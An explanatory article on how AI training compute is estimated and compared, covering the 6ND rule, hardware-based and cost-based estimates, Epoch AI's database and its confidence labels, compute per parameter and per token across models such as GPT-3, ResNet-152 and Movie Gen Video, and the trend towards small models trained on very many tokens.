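# How AI training compute is divided among kinds of model, and how its growth is projected

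## What training compute is and how it is estimated

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training searches for good values for them. The developer breaks the training data into tokens and passes them through the model in batches. Text tokens are words or pieces of words, and image tokens are often small patches. For each batch, the model makes predictions, and software measures their error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. A training run repeats this until the data or the budget runs out. For the largest models, this takes months and uses tens of thousands of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia.

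Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip can do each second, and press reports often confuse the two. By convention, training compute includes only the run that produced the model. It excludes both the experiments a company does beforehand and inference, which is running the finished model for users.

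Forecasters track training compute partly because it summarizes reasonably well, in one number, what went into a system. It rises with the size of the model and the amount of data, and within a family of models, performance improves fairly predictably as compute increases. Outsiders can often estimate it even when a company publishes nothing, because a cluster of a hundred thousand chips is hard to hide. It also depends on the supply of chips and the money to buy them, which are themselves forecast. Laws now use it as well. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds, warns that regulators who expect too few may lack the staff to apply their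 own rules, or may burden far more developers than they intended.

People quote the growth of training compute as a yearly factor, as orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) a year, or as a doubling time. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by log₁₀(g) OOM a year and doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Growth of 5 times a year is therefore 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Our World in Data, a research publisher at Oxford, puts the growth for notable models since 2010 at roughly 4.3 times a year, which is 0.63 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months. The difference between these rates compounds, so over five years compute grows by a factor of about 1,500 at 4.3 times a year and about 3,100 at 5 times a year.

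### Counting the operations

When a developer doesn't report a model's training compute, the best way to estimate it is to count the arithmetic operations used in training. Most published figures come from the database of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit. According to its documentation, *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers counting operations wherever enough details are public. The main alternative requires a guess at how efficiently the chips ran.

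In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

To learn anything the model also needs a backward pass, in which the software works from the error at the output back through the layers. At each layer it has to compute how the error depends on that layer's parameters, because this determines how they should change. It also has to compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that result to do its own calculation. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass did, so the backward pass comes to 4N. Forward and backward together make 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens:

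C = 6ND

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it presented in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens. The model has 175 billion parameters. For each token, a forward pass takes 350 billion FLOP and a backward pass takes 700 billion, so training requires 1.05 trillion FLOP per token. Multiplying this by 300 billion tokens gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The general form of the rule is 3 × forward FLOP per example × number of examples × number of passes over the data. An example can be a token, an image or a position on a game board. For transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, a forward pass takes close to 2N FLOP per token, so the general form reduces to 6ND, provided D counts a repeated token each time it appears. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, the same small filter is applied at many positions in the picture, so each parameter accounts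 for far more than 2 FLOP per image. The forward FLOP must then be calculated layer by layer, and Epoch AI publishes a table of formulas for this.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters (the experts), so N must count only the parameters that are active for a token. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes about as much compute per token as a dense model with 50 billion. Using the full trillion in the formula overstates the compute by a factor of 20.

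For the original transformer, introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, the shortcut 6ND gives over a third more compute than a layer-by-layer count. Epoch AI, which uses this model as a worked example, adds up the layers and gets 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for a forward pass. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹, or about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With the 213 million parameters that the paper reports, 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

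Most of that gap comes from one input in the layer count. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that let one token use information from others, and Epoch AI enters 64 as the width of the vector that each head takes as input. Each head actually takes the full vector of 1,024 numbers, and only its output is 64 wide. Using 1,024 instead brings the total for the layers to 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within 3 per cent of the shortcut. The error matters little by the standards of this field, where an estimate that is off by a factor of three still counts as good, but it suggests that the simple rule can be safer than a detailed count, which leaves more room for mistakes.

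The 6ND rule omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which depends on how much text the model reads at once. GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens at a time, and the comparisons add at most about 3 per cent to its total. This addition grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the comparisons would take as much compute as everything else at about 74,000 tokens, so the rule underestimates the compute needed to train on very long documents.

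### Working from chips and time

When a developer keeps the parameters and tokens to itself, the hardware offers another way in:

C = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs. Its worked example is iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's image model ImageGPT. OpenAI reported that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. OpenAI did not give the number format, so Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumed 30 per cent utilisation. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion FLOP/s and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

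GPT-4, from 2023, is the better-known case. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data from the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that the model was trained on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 35 per cent utilisation for 95 days, the chips would have performed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the full ranges for utilisation and duration give 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, but the match is weak confirmation because that figure also rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and duration, quite possibly the same ones.

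### Testing the method on GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has the highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 3,000 times the figure for GPT-3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's number of parameters, so outsiders cannot count its operations, though they do know something about the chips.

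OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, a system with 72 GPUs in each rack. In the body of the article, PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives his figure as 100,000 server racks, which would be 7.2 million GPUs. Both the headline and a quotation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, show that this is an error.

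It is easy to overstate the speed of these chips by a factor of two, because NVIDIA advertises the rate with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications if the parameters contain zeros in a set pattern. Ordinary training doesn't benefit from this feature. The advertised rate for a rack of 72 GPUs at 16-bit precision is 360 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), or 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU. The dense rate, without sparsity, is half that, 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which is the figure SemiAnalysis lists. The tables of Glenn K. Lockwood, a specialist in high-performance computing, give both rates, along with a slightly lower dense rate of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for the version of the chip that goes into conventional servers. NVIDIA gives the same 16-bit figure for the original Blackwell racks and their successor, the GB300, so it doesn't matter which of them OpenAI used.

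So 100,000 GPUs at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and an assumed 35 per cent utilisation perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. To reach 9.4 × 10²⁶ they would need 124 days, or about four months. The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Days that 100,000 GPUs need for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% utilisation | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 145 | 124 | 87 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 73 | 62 | 44 |

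A four-month training run is consistent with the public timeline. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was "training right now" what he expected to be the world's best model, at the Abilene site in Texas. The web page *GPT 6*, which collects such statements, takes this model to be the one later released as Astra. The release came just under six months after Altman's remark. A four-month run that began around the time of the remark would have left nearly two months for the rest of the work, and more if the run was already well under way.

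Epoch AI probably had little information besides the same chip count, so the agreement shows little more than that the estimate is possible. The chip count may also cover only part of the training. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, the long first stage on general data (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and the other later stages, would require additional compute, but how much is not public.

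### Estimates from cost and from benchmark scores

When only the cost of a training run is known, dividing it by the rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which can then be used in the hardware formula. With made-up but realistic numbers, $30 million at $2 an hour buys 15 million hours on an Nvidia H100, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 35 per cent utilisation yields 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Mistral Large, a French model, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by combining the known cost of training with the prices of the cloud company Scaleway. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there was only a comment that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI took this to mean between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4 × 10²⁵, close to the geometric mean of the two. Such estimates will be wrong if the quoted cost covers salaries or failed experiments, or reflects a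 company's own chips rather than rented ones.

When there is no information on spending or hardware either, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, coding and other abilities. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

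Epoch AI tested this method by holding out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true value of 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴, against a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method overestimates the compute of models that use it unusually well.

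The same problem gets worse with time because developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute. A curve fitted to last year's models therefore overstates the compute used for this year's. Epoch AI limited the fit to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it chose not to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came too late. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer. Nearly all leading models now reason in this way, so the original method is of little use for them. Researchers also cannot use the resulting estimates as evidence of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because Epoch AI assumed that relation to produce them. The database marks these entries so that users can remove them.

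### What belongs in the count

Even someone with full access to a company's records would have to make some choices about what to count.

Number precision is the most obvious of them. Chips can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process. SemiAnalysis lists the Blackwell chip's dense rate as 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 5,000 trillion at 8 and 10,000 trillion at 4. Epoch AI counts operations the same way whatever the format, with a combined multiply-and-add counting as two. This rule is simple, but it means a company can double its FLOP by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers on the same chips for the same number of days, though nobody would say that the model had received twice as much training. If OpenAI trained Astra mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips over four months could have performed nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some researchers fix the precision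 to make comparisons across years. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses 16-bit rates to convert the capacity of new data centres.

Sources differ on whether training compute includes fine-tuning. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents the database to the public, defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning. Epoch AI's documentation includes pre-training and any existing model that a developer builds on in the total, but puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. This difference hardly mattered when fine-tuning was a small final step, but it does now. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, reinforcement learning for reasoning is growing so much faster than pre-training that tripling it would soon be similar to tripling the whole budget.

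Training compute is hardest to count when a second model is involved. Developers often have a large model (the teacher) write training text, called synthetic data, for a smaller one (the student). They may also train the student to match the teacher's predictions token by token, which is called distillation. Suppose the teacher has ten times the student's N parameters. Training the student on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and running a forward pass of the teacher over the same tokens takes 2 × 10N × D, or 20ND. The student's training compute could therefore be 6ND if only its own training is counted, 26ND if the teacher's forward pass is included, or far more if the teacher's training is included as well.

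The usual practice is to count only the student's own run. This is reasonable because a teacher may serve many students, and adding its full compute to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly. But it makes distilled models appear to require less compute than the whole process used, and it would let a developer stay below a legal threshold by moving work into the teacher. Apparently in anticipation of this, recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts. Companies also treat the matter as significant. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he added that its training had not "involved a larger or more expensive model", a remark that Epoch AI records beside its estimate. The boundary between a model's own training and the work of other models is even less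 clear for Astra. OpenAI told Axios and other reporters that it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

### The database behind the figures

Epoch AI's database holds over 3,700 models, the oldest from the 1950s. To get in, a model needs reliable documentation, a component that learns, and an actual training run with results. A smaller group carries the label "notable", and most published trends rest on that group. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if any one of the following holds:

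- its paper has more than 5,000 citations (an older description on Epoch AI's site still has 1,000)
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- it has more than a million monthly users
- it was the best existing model at some task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark
- it has comparable historical importance, or Epoch AI's staff judge it equally notable

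The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive training run. Once that run costs $500 million, a model has to cost $5 million to qualify by cost alone. Where a family comes in several sizes, Epoch AI gives preference to the model with the most compute. Both rules skew the notable group towards large models, which makes it useful for studying the frontier but a poor sample of everything that developers train. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, and Epoch AI says its coverage is most thorough in these two fields. It warns that coverage of audio and other specialised fields is probably patchier. The database has only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

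On 2 December 2026 Our World in Data counted 1,102 notable models, about half of which had no compute figure. Many of those without one are the newest leading models, so the gaps are not random. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. None is for an Anthropic model, yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores above Astra on one broad index of ability. Anthropic's absence seems more likely to be due to a missing or very uncertain estimate than to a small training run.

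For models that have a figure, Our World in Data shows whether the developer reported it or Epoch AI estimated it, and by what method. Each record has a confidence label, which since June 2024 has stood for a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, and would apply if a company's technical paper disclosed that it had used 30,000 H100s for 45 days. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, for instance when the number of chips comes from a detailed leak or from an engineer on a podcast. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, and covers guesses based on the compute of models with similar abilities. The label describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure can be more certain than its label.

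When an estimate could be off by a factor of 3 either way, the top of its range is nine times the bottom. For a speculative record, which could be off by a factor of 31, the top is nearly a thousand times the bottom. If the largest runs grow 5 times a year, a factor of 3 equals about 8 months of growth, a factor of 10 about 17 months, and a factor of 31 a little over two years. A single speculative estimate is therefore too imprecise to show whether a model belongs with this year's largest runs or with those of two years ago.

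## Compute per parameter and per unit of data

Two models with the same training compute can be very different: one large and trained on little data, the other small and trained on a great deal. Dividing the compute by the number of parameters (C/N) or by the amount of data (C/D) tells them apart. For a dense transformer, where C = 6ND, the ratios are simple:

C/N = 6D

C/D = 6N

Training compute per parameter is six times the number of training tokens, and compute per token is six times the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training used 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per parameter and about 10¹² FLOP per token.

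DeepMind trained its language models Gopher and Chinchilla with almost the same compute but divided it differently between parameters and data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters, 325 billion tokens and 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, 1.34 trillion tokens and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 2 × 10¹² FLOP per parameter for Gopher and 8 × 10¹² for Chinchilla. Chinchilla performed better, and developers have since trained on far more data per parameter.

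The factor of 6 holds only if each parameter acts once on each token. In other designs the factor can be over a thousand or well under one, so compute per parameter no longer indicates the amount of training data.

### Weight reuse and idle weights

ResNet-152, which Microsoft presented in 2015, is a convolutional network that classifies photographs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, put a forward pass at 11.3 billion FLOP per image, but they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counted as two, the forward pass takes 22.6 billion FLOP, and training, at three times that, takes 67.8 billion per image. The software library PyTorch lists the model with 60.2 million parameters, so

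67.8 × 10⁹ / 60.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1,130 FLOP per parameter per image

A weight that acted once per image would account for 6. The average weight in ResNet-152 therefore acts about 188 times on every picture.

Compute per parameter in individual layers varies widely around the average. One early layer slides 3 × 3-pixel filters over 64 channels of the image. It has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights and applies them at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions. A similar layer near the end, with 512 channels, has 2.4 million weights but applies them at only 7 × 7 = 49 positions, because the network has shrunk the picture by then. Each layer takes 116 million multiply-adds, although the later one has 64 times the parameters. Kaiming He and colleagues designed the network to keep the compute per layer constant by doubling the number of filters each time they halved the picture's height and width. The last layer, which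 turns 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000 categories, uses each weight only once per image.

Training ran for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images. That is 154 million images, or 120 passes over a dataset of 1.28 million. At 67.8 billion FLOP per image, the total is 1.04 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 1.0 × 10¹⁹. Using the number of images as D in 6ND would give 5.5 × 10¹⁶, which is too low by the same factor of 188.

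Some language models take less compute per parameter, because only part of the model is active for any given token. In Google's T5, one half of the model reads the input and the other half writes the output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, therefore counts only half of T5's parameters as active for each token, which makes 3 FLOP per parameter per token. Mixture-of-experts models use a much smaller share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its training takes about a third of a FLOP per parameter per token, averaged over all its parameters.

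An image model trained on a modest number of pictures can have the same ratio of compute to parameters (C/N) as a sparse language model trained on trillions of words. C/N divided by 6 can be read as the number of times the average weight was used during training, which is 29 billion for ResNet-152 and 300 billion for GPT-3.

### Words, tokens, patches and frames

A more basic problem with compute per unit of data is that the units differ. Our World in Data (2025) notes that the unit may be tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models. Its dataset sizes, which come from Epoch AI, also count each example once, however often it is used in training, whereas the D in 6ND includes every repeat. The two counts are close for most large language models, because developers have usually trained on each piece of text about once. For ResNet-152 they differ by a factor of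 120, so training used 68 billion FLOP per image viewed, or 8 trillion per distinct image.

Vision transformers convert images into tokens. ViT-22B, a Google model with 21.7 billion parameters, divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, giving 16 × 16 = 256 patches, and treats each patch as a token. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained it on about 4 billion images, or roughly a trillion patches, as they report in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*. This dataset is about three quarters the size of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens when counted in patches, but 350 times smaller when counted in images. ViT-22B went over its data about three times (177,000 steps of some 65,000 images), so it processed 2.9 trillion tokens in training, twice as many as Chinchilla.

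The conversion is useful for counting operations, but I would not treat it as a measure of information. Doubling a picture's height and width gives four times as many patches of the same size, but often adds little for a model to learn.

With patches as D, the 6ND rule gives 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP for ViT-22B, twice the 1.9 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's table. The higher figure is probably right, because the steps, batch size and number of passes that Djolonga and colleagues report are consistent with one another. Counting each multiply-and-add as one operation instead of two would produce a gap of this size, but there may be another cause.

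Movie Gen Video, a 30-billion-parameter transformer that Meta presented in *Movie Gen* (2024), works on compressed clips. A separate network first shrinks each clip eightfold in time, height and width, and each 2 × 2 square of the result becomes a token. A clip of 256 frames at 768 × 768 pixels becomes 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens, while a still image at 256 × 256 pixels becomes 256. One clip holds as many tokens as 288 such images, though a database may count each as one data point.

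Meta reports how many samples the model saw at each stage. If every clip had the full 256 frames, the tokens would be:

| Stage of Movie Gen Video's training | Samples seen | Tokens per sample | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.5 trillion |
| Clips, 256 pixels | 395 million | 8,192 | 3.2 trillion |
| Clips, 768 pixels | 74 million | 73,728 | 5.4 trillion |

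For Movie Gen Video, with 30 billion parameters and 9.2 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 1.65 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's 1.6 × 10²⁴. But this leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which is large here. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI paper behind the 6N shortcut, treats that compute as small only when the model's width is more than a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once. Movie Gen Video processes up to 73,728 tokens at once, and its width of 6,144 is exactly a twelfth of that. It also compares every token with every other, whereas a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Over its 48 layers, the comparisons take 4 × 73,728 × 6,144 × 48 = 8.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token in a forward pass, against 6 × 10¹⁰ for the weights. Including them at every stage brings the total to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly double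 Epoch AI's figure. The true number is somewhat lower, since many clips were shorter.

Movie Gen Video also learns differently from a language model. Each time the training software draws a clip, it mixes in a random amount of noise, and the model learns to predict the direction from the noise back to the clip. Each use of a clip involves only one noise level, so it takes no more compute than an ordinary training example. Reusing a clip with different noise gives the model something new to predict, so repetition is probably less wasteful than it is with text. The 469 million clip uses came from a dataset on the order of 100 million clips, so the compute per distinct clip is several times the compute per use.

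### Eight models compared

The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, and the parameter counts are as published. The last column counts data each time the model trained on it. For example, AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that set off the deep learning boom, trained on 1.2 million images about 90 times.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | FLOP per parameter | FLOP per unit of data |
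|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 60 million | 7.8 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁹ per image |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 60 million | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁰ per image |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 1.8 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹² per token |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 8.3 × 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹¹ per token |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 1.9 × 10²³ | 21.7 billion | 8.7 × 10¹² | 6 × 10¹⁰ per patch |
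| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 9.4 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹² per token |
| Movie Gen Video (2024) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion | 5.3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ per token |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), all parameters | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 671 billion | 5.1 × 10¹² | 2.3 × 10¹¹ per token |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024), active parameters | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 37 billion | 9.2 × 10¹³ | 2.3 × 10¹¹ per token |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 have the same number of parameters and were trained on much the same images, yet ResNet-152 received about 21 times the compute per parameter. Most of the difference comes from weight reuse. Nearly all of AlexNet's parameters are in its last three layers, where each is used once per image, while almost all of ResNet-152's are in filters, which are applied at many positions in each image.

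Among the dense language models, compute per parameter differs only because of the amount of training data. Chinchilla has 4.7 times GPT-3's compute per parameter because it trained on 4.7 times as many tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, 11 times as many as Chinchilla, so its compute per parameter is 11 times as high. In the last column, these three models rank by size, with Chinchilla lowest.

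ViT-22B's compute per parameter is 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP by the recount above, about twice Chinchilla's, as expected from training on twice as many tokens. The database's compute figure for ViT-22B gives a ratio close to Chinchilla's only by coincidence. Including the comparisons between tokens raises Movie Gen Video's compute per parameter to about 10¹⁴ FLOP. The ratio then no longer indicates the amount of training data, because more than half of the compute in the high-resolution stage goes to these comparisons, which use no parameters.

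DeepSeek-V3 has less training compute per parameter than Chinchilla if all its parameters are counted, but about as much as Llama 3.1-405B if only the active ones are. Active parameters are better for judging how much data passed through each working weight, and they also determine the compute needed to run the model. The other 634 billion parameters are trained too, because different tokens go to different experts and every expert learns from some of the data. The total is therefore the better guide to how much the model can store and how much memory it needs. A comparison between a dense and a sparse model should give both figures.

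Errors in either quantity carry over to these ratios. If the compute and the parameter count could each be off by a factor of 3, the ratio could be off by a factor of 9. ViT-22B and Movie Gen Video show that an error of a factor of 2 is possible even when the developer has published nearly everything. No ratio can be calculated for GPT-6 Astra because its parameter count is secret.

### How fast datasets have grown

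Growth rates are easier to compare across classes than dataset sizes, because the unit cancels out. In the decades up to 2022, language datasets grew by about 0.22 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 1.7 times, and vision datasets by 0.09 OOM, or 1.2 times. Speech datasets grew by 0.21 OOM a year and games datasets by 0.09, but those two rates are each based on a dozen or so systems. Growth rates can still mislead if what counts as a data point changes. If developers move from small pictures to large ones, or from pictures to video clips, the number of tokens grows while the number of data points may stay the same.

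Growth in language datasets has since sped up. Epoch AI puts it at 3.7 times a year, based on data from 2010 to August 2025. The record size has grown more slowly in recent years, by 2.2 times a year, from about a trillion data points for Google's mT5 in October 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in April 2025. One reason to expect a slowdown is that the largest public collections of text, such as Common Crawl, are only about ten times larger than the datasets of the largest models, even before low-quality text is filtered out. At 3.7 times a year, datasets would grow tenfold in 21 months.

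Epoch AI's table mixes words and tokens. Its figures of 9 trillion data points for the American model DBRX and 2.6 trillion for Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi, are in words. Epoch AI's table of tokens per parameter lists 12 trillion and 3.5 trillion for the same models, because a token is about three quarters of an English word. Other rows of the first table, including the one for Llama 3.1-405B, are in tokens. Mixing the units has little effect on a trend over 15 years but can mislead anyone comparing two models.

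The largest entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is four times the next. OpenAI did not publish that number. It is close to the model's estimated compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, divided by six times its 5.1 billion active parameters, so it was probably inferred from the compute. Using it to calculate compute per parameter would therefore be circular.

Parameter counts have grown more slowly than compute, which has doubled about every six months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months between 2000 and 2021. These rates imply that compute per parameter doubled every 8 or 9 months. Language models were an exception between 2016 and 2018, when their parameter counts began doubling every 4 to 8 months. Their size was then growing about as fast as compute, which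 left little compute for training on more data per parameter. GPT-3, trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, is a product of that period.

### Small models with long training

This trend has reversed since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in language models with downloadable weights grew by a factor of 3.1 a year from 2022 to mid-2025. By then, recent models were trained on about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla, whose ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for a compute-optimal model.

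Part of that rise comes from the switch to mixture-of-experts models, which have fewer active parameters for a given size. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3 has 400 tokens per active parameter but 22 per total parameter. For Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, the numbers are 484 and 15.5. Both models' ratios of tokens to total parameters are fairly close to Chinchilla's.

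Dense models of about the same size make a cleaner test:

| Dense language model | Released | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 248 |

This is growth of about 2.8 times a year with hardly any change in size, so most of the trend is real.

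The ratio of training tokens to parameters is higher still among small models. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with 36 trillion tokens and Liquid AI's LFM-2.5-1.2B with 28 trillion. These are about 21,000 and 24,000 tokens per parameter, over a thousand times Chinchilla's ratio. Qwen3-1.7B took 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

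Judged by training alone, this is wasteful, because a larger model with fewer tokens would reach a lower error for the same compute. The reason for doing it is the cost of use. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the smaller Llama 3 models as trained far beyond the compute-optimal point, trading training compute for cheaper inference. Running a dense model takes about 2N FLOP per token. If it trains on D tokens and then processes T tokens for its users, the compute over its lifetime is

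6ND + 2NT

and use overtakes training once T exceeds 3D. A model that trained on 15 trillion tokens gets there after 45 trillion. Both terms shrink with N, so a developer who expects heavy use can afford a larger D to get a smaller N.

Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.8 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Once trained, the Llama model uses 16 billion FLOP per token, while Chinchilla uses 140 billion, so this saving offsets the extra training compute after about 1.1 trillion tokens of use. A popular chatbot can process that many tokens quickly. The two models aren't equally good, so the comparison only illustrates the scale.

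How far a model has gone past the optimum depends on which estimate of the optimum is used. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, puts the optimum for a model with a trillion parameters at 26.5 tokens per parameter by one fitting method and 94 by another. Llama 3.1-405B, at 38.5, may be above or below the optimum. A model trained on 21,000 tokens per parameter is past it by either method, and a high ratio is good evidence that the developer wanted a model that is cheap to run.

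High compute per parameter is not evidence of a large training budget. Qwen3-1.7B received 2.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per parameter, more than twice as much as Llama 3.1-405B, but its training run used a hundredth of the compute. The ratio is also a poor guide to budgets when comparing classes of model. By Epoch AI's figures, Llama 3.1-405B has less than twice the compute per parameter of Movie Gen Video, but its training run took 24 times the compute. To find out how much money goes to language or video models, one has to add up the compute of all the runs in each class and multiply by the price of compute, regardless of the number of parameters.

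## Scaling laws for different kinds of model

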